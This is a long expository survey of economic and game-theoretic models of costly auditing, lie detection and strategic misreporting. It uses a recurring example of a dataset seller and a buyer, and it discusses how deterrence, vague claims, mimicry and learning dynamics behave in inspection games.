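In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) wanted to explain why so many loans have a fixed repayment. In one reading of his model, a firm borrows money for a project whose return only the firm sees. The lender can learn the return without error, at a cost. Before the project starts, they agree which returns will lead to a check and how much the firm will pay in each case.

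Whenever there is no check, the repayment has to be constant, because otherwise the firm would always report the return with the lowest repayment. The firm must also be willing to ask for a check when the contract requires one, so its repayment plus the cost of the check must then be less than the constant. Townsend showed that, under some conditions on costs and attitudes to risk, the best contract of this kind checks only low returns. The result looks like ordinary debt, where the firm either repays a fixed sum or declares bankruptcy and lets the lender inspect the books. The firm gains nothing by lying, because its report affects the payment only when somebody checks it.

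Townsend then found that random checks can do better. Suppose the firm's return is either high or low, and the contract requires a check whenever the firm reports a low return. A firm with a high return would lose everything by lying, so it strictly prefers to tell the truth. The lender can therefore check a little less often without making lying worthwhile, and both sides can share the saving. If punishment had no limit, the rate of checking could fall almost to zero, but at exactly zero nothing would discourage lying.

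Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, let the auditor make more choices. Their principal, perhaps a tax collector, doesn't know an agent's wealth. The principal sets the tax on each reported level of wealth, the probability of an audit, and the amount it takes after an audit. Efficient schemes tax higher reports more and audit them less, since rich agents gain by claiming to be poor. In an example with three levels of wealth and an audit cost of 1, the principal audits three fifths of the lowest reports, one fifth of the middle ones and none of the highest. The dataset seller is instead tempted to call bad data good, so the buyer audits "good" claims and not "bad" ones.

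An agent gets a rebate if an audit shows that its report was honest, so honest agents prefer to be audited. The principal can raise the tax before an audit and take less from honest agents afterwards, keeping their average payment the same. This makes lying less attractive, because liars don't get the rebate.

Both of these models use money to reward honesty. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a setting without payments. A principal has one object to give away and wants to give it to the agent who would create the most value with it, but only the agents know these values. The principal can check a report at a cost. In the proposed mechanism, the principal picks a favoured agent and a threshold in advance. If all the other agents report values below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the object and nobody is checked. Otherwise, the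 principal checks the agent who reported the highest value and gives that agent the object only if the check confirms the report.

The worst penalty a liar faces here is not getting the object. With p = 0, the deterrence condition would need an audit rate above 1, and a rate of 1 only removes the gain from lying. The principal therefore has to check every report that could win because it is high. It saves money by often giving the object to the favoured agent without looking at that agent's report. A data buyer could do something similar by staying with its usual supplier unless a rival claimed to be much better, and then always checking the rival's claim.

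### Many senders at once

A buyer with many sellers faces a further problem, because the sellers may respond to an audit policy in several ways. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, look for the policy that does best against the worst of these responses. A principal, such as a benefits agency, commits to an audit probability for each possible claim. A very large number of agents see these probabilities and settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the principal. The paper is a mathematical analysis with simulations, and its agents calculate their best responses instead of learning them.

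In this model, the value of a lie depends on what the agent claims, not on the truth. If a claim earns 2, the penalty for lying is 4 and the principal audits a quarter of such claims, the claim is worth 2 − 1 = 1 on average to any liar. All liars therefore choose the most profitable false claim, or one of several that tie. An agent lies if honesty would earn it less than that claim, and tells the truth if honesty would earn it more. The principal can then audit each tempting claim just enough to make it no more profitable to liars than the others, since further audits would be wasted.

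Their smallest example shows why the dataset buyer had to audit slightly more than 40 per cent of claims. Half of the agents are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An agent who falsely claims 2 earns 2 − 4a on average, which is less than the honest payment of 1 when the audit rate a is above a quarter. At rates just above a quarter, the principal's payoff is close to 15/8. At exactly a quarter, the agents with the lower entitlement are indifferent, and if all of them lie the principal gets only 1/4. So there is no best audit rate, because the principal can always improve on a rate above a quarter by moving closer to a quarter. The dataset buyer would have the same problem at exactly 40 per cent, where the buyer would earn 1.4 at k = 1 instead of nearly 2.76 if every seller with a bad item lied.

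Das and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the best payoff as the principal likes. With m possible claims, its running time grows with m². A second version is for a principal that does not know how many agents of each kind there are and must learn from its own results, even if the mix changes every round. The principal's total shortfall against the best fixed policy grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Only the principal learns in this version, while the agents still see the audit rates and immediately choose the worst equilibrium.

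The paper also proves that, under commitment, a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit never hurts the principal. If the penalty doubles, the principal can halve its audit rates without changing the agents' incentives. It then expects to collect the same amount in penalties and pays for half as many audits. The principal would gain nothing over fixed rates by adjusting its audit rates to the overall pattern of claims, provided that penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments and that no single agent can shift the pattern.

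Auditing enough to make every agent honest is not always worth the cost. In simulations with three kinds of agent, when most agents were entitled to the highest payment, the principal did best by letting everyone claim it, because nearly all audits would have been of honest agents. The principal's best policy was stricter than the policy that was best for the principal and agents combined, because a false claim costs the principal the whole overpayment, while the liar's gain offsets part of that loss in the combined total.

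Das and colleagues show that when the audit budget is below a certain threshold, there is always an equilibrium in which everybody makes the highest claim, however the principal uses its audits. In the dataset example, this threshold is 40 audits per 100 items. Suppose the buyer can afford 30. If the sellers are honest, there are only 60 "good" claims, so the buyer can check half of them and lying is unprofitable. If every seller says "good", the same 30 audits cover only 30 per cent of the claims, and a lie earns 4 − 3 = 1. Both outcomes are equilibria. Each additional liar makes lying a little safer for the others, so a buyer that sets its budget on the assumption that sellers are honest may find that they all lie.

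### When audits make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that every audit reveals the truth. If an audit detects a lie only with probability d, the deterrence condition becomes ad(g + p) > g. With d = 0.8, the dataset buyer has to audit 50 per cent of "good" claims instead of 40. If d is below 0.4, the buyer can't deter lying even by auditing every claim, unless the penalty rises.

False alarms are harder to deal with because they hurt honest sellers. Suppose the seller of a good item also gains 4 from a sale, and an audit wrongly condemns one good item in ten. At an audit rate of 50 per cent, one honest seller in twenty loses the sale and pays the penalty of 6, an average loss of 0.5 per honest seller. A heavier penalty doesn't reduce this average. With a penalty of 16, the buyer can halve its audit rate, but each wrongly condemned seller loses 20 instead of 10, so the same total loss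 falls on fewer sellers. Honest sellers may also change what they are willing to claim when audits can go wrong, so the rate of lying alone doesn't show all the effects of a faulty audit.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study this problem with the example of a home exam. Students report their own scores, and the examiner can call some of them in for a supervised test. Punishing any mismatch works if the test always gives the true score, but real test scores vary, so this rule would punish honest students who had a bad day. Meir and colleagues instead base the grade on both the report and the test result, using a formula that gives students their highest expected grade when they report honestly.

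This scheme protects honest students on average but requires a lot of testing. In the simplest version, the examiner tests a student who reports a score of t, on a scale from 0 to 1, with probability t. If scores are spread evenly, the examiner tests half of the class and still gives grades that are too high by 1/12 on average. The scheme also needs grades as low as −3/4. If grades can't go below zero, Meir and colleagues conjecture that no scheme does better than a mixture of testing everyone and giving everyone full marks.

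Even an accurate audit can burden honest agents if they have to help pay for it. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) analyses creditors who claim shares of an estate too small to pay them all. Inflated claims are costly, but proving a true claim also costs something. If the estate is divided in proportion to the claims, as is most common, truthful claims cannot be guaranteed when proof has any cost at all. In some cases the last part of a true claim costs more to prove than the creditor would gain from it, so the creditor claims too little.

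### When the penalty is too small

Under the deterrence condition, an enormous penalty would let the buyer save money by hardly ever auditing, but only if the seller could pay it. Border and Sobel, who associate the argument for such penalties with the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, rule it out in their own model by assuming that an agent can't pay more than it owns. A dataset seller who can abandon its account and open a new one may have almost nothing to lose. With a penalty of 1 instead of 6, the buyer would have to audit more than 80 per cent of "good" claims.

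Meir and colleagues work out exactly how a limited penalty raises the number of audits when tests are accurate. Suppose the lowest grade the examiner can give a liar is −ξ, and everybody is guaranteed a grade of at least γ. A student who falsely reports t gets t if untested and −ξ if tested, so at an audit probability of q the lie earns (1 − q)t − qξ. Setting this equal to the guaranteed γ gives

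q = (t − γ)/(t + ξ)

With no guaranteed grade, the examiner has to test a fifth of the students who report a perfect score if ξ is 4, half if ξ is 1, and all of them if ξ is 0, in which case a liar who is caught loses only the grade. If ξ is 0 and some students have a true score of zero, the examiner has to test the whole class to give everyone exactly the right grade.

The guaranteed grade can avoid this problem, because it leaves weak students with less to gain from lying. Using the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, Meir and colleagues found that testing 20 per cent of students was enough to keep the average excess over the grade students deserved below 5 per cent of the full grade, even if the only penalty for lying was losing the grade. The dataset buyer could likewise pay 1 to any seller who admits that an item is bad, which would lower the audit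 rate the buyer needs from 40 to 30 per cent. But the payment might attract sellers who have only bad items.

### When nobody believes the commitment

Commitment is the most demanding of the three assumptions. Border and Sobel point out that their principal has two reasons not to carry out an audit when it is due. It already knows that the report is honest, because the scheme makes honesty the agent's best choice, and it would have to pay a rebate after the audit. The dataset buyer pays no rebate, but it too would spend k on a check that it expects will find nothing.

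The sellers would also be slow to notice if it cheated. A seller that makes 20 "good" claims expects about eight audits at a 40 per cent rate and six at 30 per cent, and chance alone easily produces a difference of two. A seller that learns from its payoffs responds only to the audits it undergoes, not to the announced rate.

Border and Sobel took their title from a Kurosawa film in which brigands demand tribute from a village. Under the best scheme, brigands who search a house and find that the owner told the truth must sometimes leave with nothing, but the villagers are unlikely to believe that they will. If the villagers expect the brigands to take everything after any search, the brigands can do no better than to always search after some reports and never after others, and they generally collect less. Border and Sobel suggest, not entirely seriously, that the brigands could make their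 promise believable by swearing an oath by a vengeful god. They also suggest a bureaucracy whose officials have their own reasons to follow the rules.

Some enforcers may have less need to commit. In *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, Leshem and Tabbach consider an enforcer who can still repair the harm after an offence. Such an enforcer can commit first or wait and match its effort to the amount of wrongdoing, and the value of commitment varies from case to case. The dataset buyer can also prevent the harm at the last moment by refusing a bad item, but its waiting produces the lying rates in the table.

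A practical solution is for the buyer to pay an outside auditor in advance, with no refund, and let the auditor pick the claims at random. Skipping an audit would then save nothing. But the number of prepaid audits is fixed, so the buyer has to allow for the outcome in which every seller says "good". To rule that out, it must pay for slightly more than 40 audits per 100 items, although 24 would be enough if it could count on the sellers to be honest. At k = 1 it would earn about 2.6 per item, which is less than the 2.76 it could earn with a perfectly credible promise but more than the 2.25 it earns with no commitment.

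## Vague claims, mimicry and other replies to the risk of detection

With only two kinds of item, the dataset seller could lie or admit that an item was bad. A finer scale of quality also lets it exaggerate a little or a lot, give a range instead of a figure, or say something that nobody can check. Economists have worked out how a sender uses these options when the receiver may expose a false claim, using mathematical models of rational agents that do not learn from experience. In most of these models, a liar pays no fine and loses only because the receiver thinks worse of it once the lie is exposed.

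### Imitating honest sellers

Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, studies a sender that wants the receiver's action to be as high as possible, whatever the state. A dataset seller that earned a fee on every image would be in this position. The seller claims a quality between 0 and 1. Only the buyer knows what an audit would cost it. An audit shows only whether the claim was true, so a buyer that catches a lie still has to guess the real quality from what it knows about liars.

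Whenever messages influence the buyer, the equilibrium has a threshold. Sellers above it tell the truth, and sellers below it pick at random among the claims that honest sellers make. Apart from one borderline case, liars imitate every honest claim, and the buyer audits each claim with some probability. If only honest sellers claimed 0.8, for example, the buyer would have no reason to audit that claim, so sellers with worse data would all start making it.

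For example, suppose quality is 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and the buyer's audit cost ranges from 0 to 0.3, in the same units as its squared loss. In the solution to Shaver's conditions, sellers of worthless data claim 1 about 37 per cent of the time and 0.5 the rest of the time. The buyer audits 66 per cent of the claims of 1 and 20 per cent of the claims of 0.5. Either lie brings an average order of about 0.25, which is the threshold.

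A seller with quality 0.5 could also claim 1. Without an audit it would get an order of 0.73, but after an audit the buyer would assume its data was worthless and order nothing. It would get 0.25 on average, so it does better by telling the truth. But it still gets only 0.35 when it is honest, because the buyer discounts every unaudited claim of 0.5 to allow for liars.

Sellers of worthless data keep lying even as the highest possible audit cost falls towards zero and the buyer comes to audit every claim. They lose nothing if caught, because telling the truth would also have brought an order of 0. Also, as in the inspection game, the buyer would not audit if nobody lied.

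### Staying vague to avoid an audit

In *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), the buyer can audit the seller at a cost both sides know, and the seller can claim either an exact quality or a range. In their example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and an audit costs 25/288, or about 0.087. Sellers with quality above 0.5 write "above 0.5", and sellers below 0.25 falsely write the same. Those in between truthfully write "between 0.25 and 0.5", and the buyer never audits them.

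One in three claims of "above 0.5" is false. The buyer orders 0.75 if an audit confirms the claim, 0.125 if an audit exposes a lie, and 0.54 if it does not audit. The value of an audit is w(1 − w)d², where w is the share of liars and d is the gap in average quality between honest sellers and liars. Here that is 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.625², exactly the cost of the audit, so the buyer is willing to audit some claims and not others.

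If the seller cares only about its average order, the buyer has to audit 40 per cent of these claims. A lie then brings an average order of 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.375, the same as the order for a middling claim, so middling sellers gain nothing by exaggerating. Those who are caught get only 0.125 because the buyer takes them for the worst sellers.

The buyer can do better in another equilibrium. In it, the best sellers state their exact quality, the worst sellers imitate them, and those in between all report the same range, of length 2√c, where c is the audit cost. The range has this length because w(1 − w) is at most 1/4, which makes an audit worth at most d²/4, so the buyer will pay to tell two sellers apart only if d, the gap between their qualities, is at least 2√c. At a cost of 0.087 the vague range covers 59 per cent of sellers, and at 0.01 it covers 20 per cent. At every audit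 cost, fewer than one seller in ten lies.

When an audit costs 0.087, this equilibrium reduces the buyer's expected loss from 0.083 with no information to 0.053. The gain comes from the threat of an audit, which keeps middling sellers from exaggerating. The audits themselves add nothing to it, because each is worth exactly what it costs. In Shaver's model, the buyer also gains directly from the audits, because it makes them when their cost happens to be low.

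A vague claim can be worth auditing when a more precise one is not. Suppose 80 per cent of datasets are worthless, 10 per cent have quality 0.8 and 10 per cent have quality 1, and an audit costs 0.2025. An audit of the claim "0.8" is worth at most 0.8²/4 = 0.16, so the buyer would never check it. But if sellers of both kinds of good dataset write "0.8 or 1", the average quality of their datasets is 0.9 and an audit can be worth 0.9²/4 = 0.2025, just enough to justify checking. Sadakane and Tam compare this to a broad quality standard in a market full of bad products.

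Whether middling sellers can stay vague depends on how the buyer responds to a claim that nobody normally makes. Sadakane and Tam assume the buyer thinks the worst of anyone who makes such a claim. Shaver assumes the buyer believes it, in which case the best of the middling sellers would leave the vague group and state their exact quality. A learning buyer's response would instead depend on what happened the last time it met such a claim, as responses to unused messages did in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations.

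### Auditing the claim or the state

Relabelling a sample of images reveals how good the labels are as well as whether the seller's claim was true. An audit that checks only the claim is just as informative when items are either good or bad, because exposing a false "good" also reveals that the item is bad. But the choice of audit can matter a lot when quality has many levels, and the more informative audit can be worse for the buyer.

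If an audit reveals the state, the buyer orders according to the true quality, even from a seller caught lying. A middling seller who claims top quality no longer risks being mistaken for the worst, so it loses nothing by making the claim. Sadakane and Tam prove that the seller's messages then carry no information. The buyer audits every seller if an audit costs less than the variance of quality (1/12 in the example) and none if it costs more. At a cost of 0.01, the buyer's expected loss is 0.0100 with audits of the state and 0.0087 with audits of the claim. At 0.087, audits of the state are not worthwhile, while audits of the claim still reduce the loss by more than a third.

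This comparison assumes that both kinds of audit cost the same and that liars pay no fine. A deposit that the seller forfeits for any false claim would restore the threat, even if the audit revealed the exact quality.

### When a small chance of detection is enough

The sellers in these models always want a larger order, whereas *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) returns to Crawford and Sobel's seller, who wants an order only slightly above the right one. The buyer detects a false claim automatically, at no cost, with probability p. Without detection, a seller with a bias of 0.1 can credibly distinguish only two levels of quality. With detection, a p of about 4.2 per cent is enough for an equilibrium in which every seller reveals its exact quality.

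This works because the buyer can respond to a lie with an order that the seller dislikes. If the buyer detects a false claim of 0.5 or more, it orders 0, and if it detects a false claim below 0.5, it orders 1. Suppose p is 5 per cent and the quality is 0.5, so the seller would like an order of 0.6. An honest seller loses 0.1² = 0.01. A seller that claims 0.6 usually gets the order it wants, but one time in twenty the buyer orders 0 and the seller loses 0.6² = 0.36, which makes its average loss 0.018.

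More generally, a false claim carries a penalty of p(1 − p)D² even for the best-placed liar, where D is the distance between the claim and the punishing order. With these responses D is at least 1/2, so honesty is stable whenever p(1 − p)/4 is at least b². A bias of 0.2 requires a detection rate of at least 20 per cent. Above a bias of 0.25, no detection rate below 100 per cent produces full revelation.

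Full revelation can also fail because detection is too reliable. If sellers can state only exact figures and the bias is 0.1, it fails when the chance of detecting a lie is above about 98.4 per cent but below 100 per cent. At 99 per cent, a seller with quality 0.9 wants an order of 1 and can get it by falsely claiming 0.15, because the buyer will almost certainly detect the lie and punish it with an order of 1. The buyer cannot punish such claims with a small order instead, because a seller of worthless data, who wants an order of 0.1, would then gain by claiming 0.15.

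Vague language solves this problem. Suppose sellers write something like "at least 0.15", and the buyer reads this as exactly 0.15. The statement is true of a seller with quality 0.9, so that seller can't use it to get caught lying on purpose. With such messages, full revelation is possible at every detection rate above the lower limit.

Full revelation is only one of several equilibria, and it depends on automatic detection, because a buyer that has not committed to checking would not pay to check sellers who never lie. A buyer that learns from experience also cannot learn how to respond to a lie if it never encounters one.

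### When better detection brings more lies

Ederer and Min (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, reach the opposite result with a sender that commits to its messages. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender announces how it will report each state before learning the state, and cannot deviate later. A company could do something similar by freezing its sales agent's policy and letting buyers study it.

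Suppose a third of the datasets are good, and the buyer buys only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that a dataset is good. The buyer automatically detects each lie with probability q. The seller wants to sell everything and chooses how often to lie. Ederer and Min's formulas give these results:

| Lies detected | Bad data called good | Good data called bad | Datasets sold | Buyer's correct decisions |
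|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 25% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 75% | 93% | 53% | 53% | 80% |

With no detection, the seller calls half of the bad data "good", which leaves the buyer just willing to believe the claim. Better detection removes some of the false claims, so the remaining claims become more credible. The seller then lies more, which cancels the gain in credibility. Until the detection rate reaches 50 per cent, the buyer gains nothing from detection and would do equally well by never buying.

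Above 50 per cent, the seller has no more bad data to lie about, and further improvements in detection reduce its sales. It now calls some good data "bad" too, which keeps the buyer willing to buy even after hearing "bad". The seller can safely use that message for data that really are bad, because the buyer never mistakes a true statement for a lie.

With a third level of quality, lie detection can become useless. The seller calls excellent data "good" and good data "excellent", and uses both labels for some of the worthless data. Each of these labels is then always false, so the buyer learns nothing from detecting the lie.

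This result depends mainly on commitment. A seller that could change its messages after seeing the data would call all the bad data good, and the buyer would stop believing it. Ederer and Min find that when the seller cannot commit at all, better detection always helps the buyer. They also cite a similar model without commitment, by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, in which better detection makes senders more truthful. But partial commitment can be enough to produce the result. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, the buyer still gains nothing if the seller's commitment holds only one time in three.

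How well a buyer can deter lies also depends on what the seller wants. In Balbuzanov's model, the seller dislikes orders that are too large or too small, so the buyer can deter a lie with either. In Ederer and Min's model, the seller wants every sale, so the buyer can only refuse to buy. That may not deter a seller with bad data, who might have been refused even after telling the truth.

Commitment also makes auditing the claim less useful to the buyer than learning the state directly, because a committed seller can adjust its lies to a lie detector but cannot affect how often the buyer discovers the state. If Ederer and Min's buyer learned the state with probability q whatever the seller said, the seller would go on lying about half of the bad data, since more lying would only destroy its credibility. With q at 50 per cent, the buyer would decide correctly 83 per cent of the time, compared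 with 67 per cent when it detects only lies.

Who adapts faster probably determines which case fits a learning seller. A seller has little commitment if it responds quickly to each sale, and more if it changes slowly while buyers study its habits, as the slow learner in Calvano's study does.

### Publishing less when audits become cheaper

A seller can also respond to audits by providing less information. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026), a committed sender pays for a public test, which costs more if it is more informative. Many receivers see the result, and each can then pay a privately known cost to learn the state. An audit may stop a buyer from buying bad data, but it may also persuade a sceptical buyer that the data are good. The seller can therefore save money by leaving some of the testing to its customers.

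Cheaper audits can leave both sides worse off. Suppose 20 per cent of datasets are good, a wrong decision costs a buyer 1, and every buyer must be at least 50 per cent sure that a dataset is good before buying it. Audit costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If public information costs 2.5 in the model's units, the seller's best test removes most of the bad datasets and leaves the rest with an even chance of being good. On average, 20 per cent of buyers audit, and a buyer's expected loss, including audit costs, is 0.15.

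If the highest audit cost falls to 0.5, every buyer would check a dataset that has an even chance of being good. The test then no longer wins any sales from buyers who do not check, so the seller stops testing. The share of buyers who audit doubles to 40 per cent, but their expected loss rises to 0.16 because they no longer have the test result. The seller's payoff falls from 0.15 to 0.08.

Lukyanov and Safaryan show that this can also happen when buyers differ slightly in how sure they need to be, though not at every price of information. When public tests are cheap enough, cheaper audits can make the seller publish a more informative test, so that buyers who check are less likely to reject its recommendation.

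### Whether a vague claim is honest

Sadakane and Tam's middling seller is vague and honest when it writes "between 0.25 and 0.5", because the statement is true and the buyer learns something from it. Other vague statements are harder to classify as honest or dishonest, as the study of criminal suspects shows.

Psychologists have developed a lie-detection method called the Verifiability Approach, in which an examiner counts the details in a statement that somebody could check. Liars want to include such details to make a story convincing, but each one raises the risk of exposure. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, report that examiners who use the method are right in about 70 per cent of cases, compared with about 54 per cent for those who rely on facial expressions and other behaviour. The method works better when suspects know about it, because truthful suspects then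 add more checkable details than liars do.

Their model has a suspect who is innocent or guilty and a judge who can pay to check the suspect's statement. The suspect gives either a precise statement or a vague one, and checks are more reliable when the statement is precise. They assume that innocent suspects are always precise, so the judge convicts anyone who is vague. Guilty suspects sometimes invent a precise story and sometimes stay vague.

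Suppose 60 per cent of suspects are innocent, the judge values every correct verdict at 1, and a check lowers the judge's payoff by 0.1 and is right 90 per cent of the time. A guilty suspect gains 1 from an acquittal and loses 1 if convicted after failing a check. This example leaves out the mental effort of inventing a story, which the full model includes. Guilty suspects then lie 37.5 per cent of the time, and the judge checks 56 per cent of precise statements. If the penalty doubles, the judge checks only 37 per cent and guilty suspects lie just as often, as in the inspection game. If the penalty stays at 1 but checks are right 95 per cent of the time, lying falls to 26 per cent.

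Ioannidis and colleagues define vagueness by what the judge can check. They count "I was home alone sleeping in my bed" as vague because it is hard to verify, even though its meaning is clear. A guilty suspect who says it is also lying. "I was on planet earth" is vague too, but it is true of everybody, so a guilty suspect who says it is honest if honesty requires only that speakers believe what they say.

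The judge in the model also learns more from a vague suspect than from an innocent one. Only guilty suspects are vague, so a vague statement reveals guilt with certainty. An innocent suspect's true and detailed statement leaves some doubt, because some guilty suspects imitate it. A speaker who tries to hide the truth without saying anything false can therefore still reveal it to a listener who knows why people are vague.

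A listener who does not know that vagueness can be a sign of evasion learns nothing from a statement like "I was on planet earth". If audits lead a learning seller to replace false figures with such statements, it lies less often, but an inexperienced buyer is no better informed. Vague statements are not always evasive, though. *Truth and Deception* analyses a language too coarse to express everything the sender knows, so even a sender with nothing to hide cannot be exact. To distinguish evasion from the limits of the language, an experimenter has to record both what the sender said and what it could have said.

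## Whether learning settles when audits are costly

In the equilibrium at k = 1, 37.5 per cent of sellers with bad items lie and the buyer audits 40 per cent of "good" claims. Agents that learn from payoffs get no direct reward for matching these rates, because at equilibrium each side's options have the same expected payoff. They can only find the rates by overshooting and correcting.

Suppose only 10 per cent of sellers with bad items lie, and the buyer audits 40 per cent of claims. Out of 100 items there are 60 true "good" claims and 4 false ones. Auditing all 64 would cost 64 and save only 20, so the buyer learns to audit less. Once the audit rate falls to 30 per cent, a lie earns 1 on average, and lying spreads. Audits start to pay again when more than 37.5 per cent of sellers with bad items lie. When 60 per cent lie, for example, auditing all 84 claims would cost 84 and save 120. The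 buyer therefore audits more, and lying loses money once the audit rate passes 40 per cent. Lies are still common at that point, so the buyer keeps increasing its audits until lying falls below 37.5 per cent. Audits then stop paying, and the cycle starts again.

### Which learners settle

Whether these swings die out depends on how the agents learn. Under the replicator equation, in which successful strategies spread through a population, the swings never die out. A formula of Ishikawa and Fontanari's implies that, in this example, x^0.6 × (1 − x), where x is the lying rate, has the same value at the lowest and highest lying rates of a cycle. If lying falls to 10 per cent at its lowest, it rises to about 73 per cent at its highest, and the same cycle repeats indefinitely.

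*Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves that the replicator equation keeps returning close to its starting point in a broad class of games, to which the inspection game in effect belongs. The averages over time still converge to the equilibrium, so on average the seller lies 37.5 per cent of the time and the buyer earns 2.25 per item. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) finds that a family of "no-regret" methods also keeps returning close to its starting point. A no-regret learner eventually earns, on average, at least as much as the best single action would have earned in hindsight, and it can do so without ever settling.

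These results assume that learning is continuous. A learner that moves in steps can overshoot at each step. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how, under multiplicative weights, this widens the cycle until the agents' strategies are close to the extremes. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) extends this to learners that see only sampled moves. Once their strategies leave the middle of the range, the expected time until they return is infinite. A market like this would have the long dishonest spells that don't show up in an average lying rate.

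When each side has two options, fictitious play always settles on average, as it did in matching pennies, meaning that the agents' beliefs about how often the other takes each action converge to the equilibrium. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) notes that the continuous version follows the same path as best-response dynamics, but exponentially more slowly. Best-response dynamics, in which agents gradually move towards whatever is currently best, therefore spirals inwards in this game. Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026), in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, show that when both sides have two options, beliefs also converge for many learners that care about risk as well as average payoff. They also construct a game with three options on one side in which a learner that looks only at its worst outcomes never settles. A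 seller that can lie, admit the truth or be vague has three options.

Steady exploration can also make learners settle. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove that a smoothed form of Q-learning always converges in games of this kind if the agents never stop exploring. At the noisy equilibrium they reach, agents choose options with higher rewards more often but still sometimes choose the worse ones.

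In this noisy equilibrium a heavier penalty does reduce lying, unlike in the ordinary one. Suppose both sides choose with probabilities proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where the payoff is per item offered and τ is the temperature from Calvano's model. The calculation gives these lying rates:

| Temperature τ | Lying with a penalty of 6 | Lying with a penalty of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 13% |
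| 0.1 | 35% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 37% |

A noisy buyer keeps auditing even when auditing is slightly worse than not auditing, so it doesn't cut its audits enough to cancel out the heavier penalty. At a temperature of 0.5 and a penalty of 16, it audits 32 per cent of claims, well above the 20 per cent that would leave a seller indifferent. As exploration fades, the extra auditing disappears and the paradox returns.

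The proof by Leonardos and colleagues applies to learning in very small steps. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, studied a more general learning rule with larger steps and found that noise does not always make learning settle. Agents settle, possibly far from the equilibrium, if they forget quickly or choose almost at random. Agents that respond sharply to payoffs cycle or behave chaotically. The researchers point out that when agents cycle, their moves come in streaks, whereas at a true mixed equilibrium each move would be independent of the last. An experimenter could look for such streaks in a log of lies and audits, even if the average lying rate matched the theory.

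### Chance in small populations

A cycle that passes close to zero lying can end by chance in a small market, because the last few liars may all switch to honesty. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated this 100,000 times for each setting, with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At the start, half the citizens committed crimes and half the inspectors inspected. Individuals sometimes copied a peer in the same role who had a higher payoff, but they never tried anything new, so a strategy that died out could not return. Every run therefore ended with all citizens behaving alike and all inspectors behaving alike.

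Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was very heavy. It also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain from crime, and was most likely to take over at penalties in between. With a light penalty, almost all inspectors have to inspect to deter crime, so the cycle passes close to universal inspection. The last inspectors who don't inspect then disappear by chance, and crime dies out afterwards.

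This result supports heavy penalties less than it may seem to. In the model, the chance that an agent copies a peer is the difference between their payoffs divided by the largest such difference in the game. A huge penalty raises that divisor and makes inspectors very slow to stop inspecting, which is why Ishikawa and Fontanari think the penalty works. A penalty that was large only in proportion to the gain did not work, which is consistent with their explanation. A real buyer's learning speed need not depend on the fine that its sellers pay. Learners that keep exploring would also reintroduce lying after it had died out, and lying would spread again if the buyer had stopped auditing by then.

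When inspectors were extremely few, the penalty had no influence, and the outcome depended on the initial crime rate. If crime began below the rate at which inspection is worthwhile, the inspectors quickly stopped inspecting and everyone turned to crime. If it began above that rate, they all inspected and crime disappeared. A market that starts out mostly honest can therefore end up entirely dishonest, because its auditors learn to stop auditing while dishonesty is still rare.

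*When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) uses the same kind of copying in a game without audits. A sender sees a coin toss and reports it truthfully or lies, and a receiver believes or disbelieves the report. The receiver wins if it ends up with the right answer, and otherwise the sender wins. In an infinite population, lying and belief rise and fall forever. In finite populations, one strategy takes over in each role, and the average time this takes grows only in proportion to population size.

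The role with less at stake usually won. Its members' payoffs differ less, so they copy each other more slowly. The other role therefore usually settles on a single strategy first, and the slower role then exploits it. If all the senders have become liars, for example, receivers learn to believe the opposite of what they hear. When the starting populations were evenly mixed, receivers were as likely to win by disbelieving liars as by believing truthful senders. The fact that receivers are usually right is therefore not evidence that senders are honest.

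### Checking less once trust is earned

Most of these models treat each encounter as new. When the same two agents meet repeatedly, the auditor can save on audits by checking a proven partner less often. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Checking the partner's move lowers an agent's payoff by 0.25. Their "trusting cooperator" checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, and then checks only a quarter of the time. If it finds a defection, it goes back to checking every round and copying the partner's last move.

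The trusting strategy competed with four others in a population of 100 agents, which tended to copy more successful ones. It was the most common strategy as long as a check cost no more than about 0.3. Tit-for-tat, which checks every round, quickly became less common as the cost rose, and at high costs most agents defected. When the trusting strategy made spot checks too rarely, the winner at moderate costs was a "trusting defector", which cooperates until it has built up trust and then betrays its partner.

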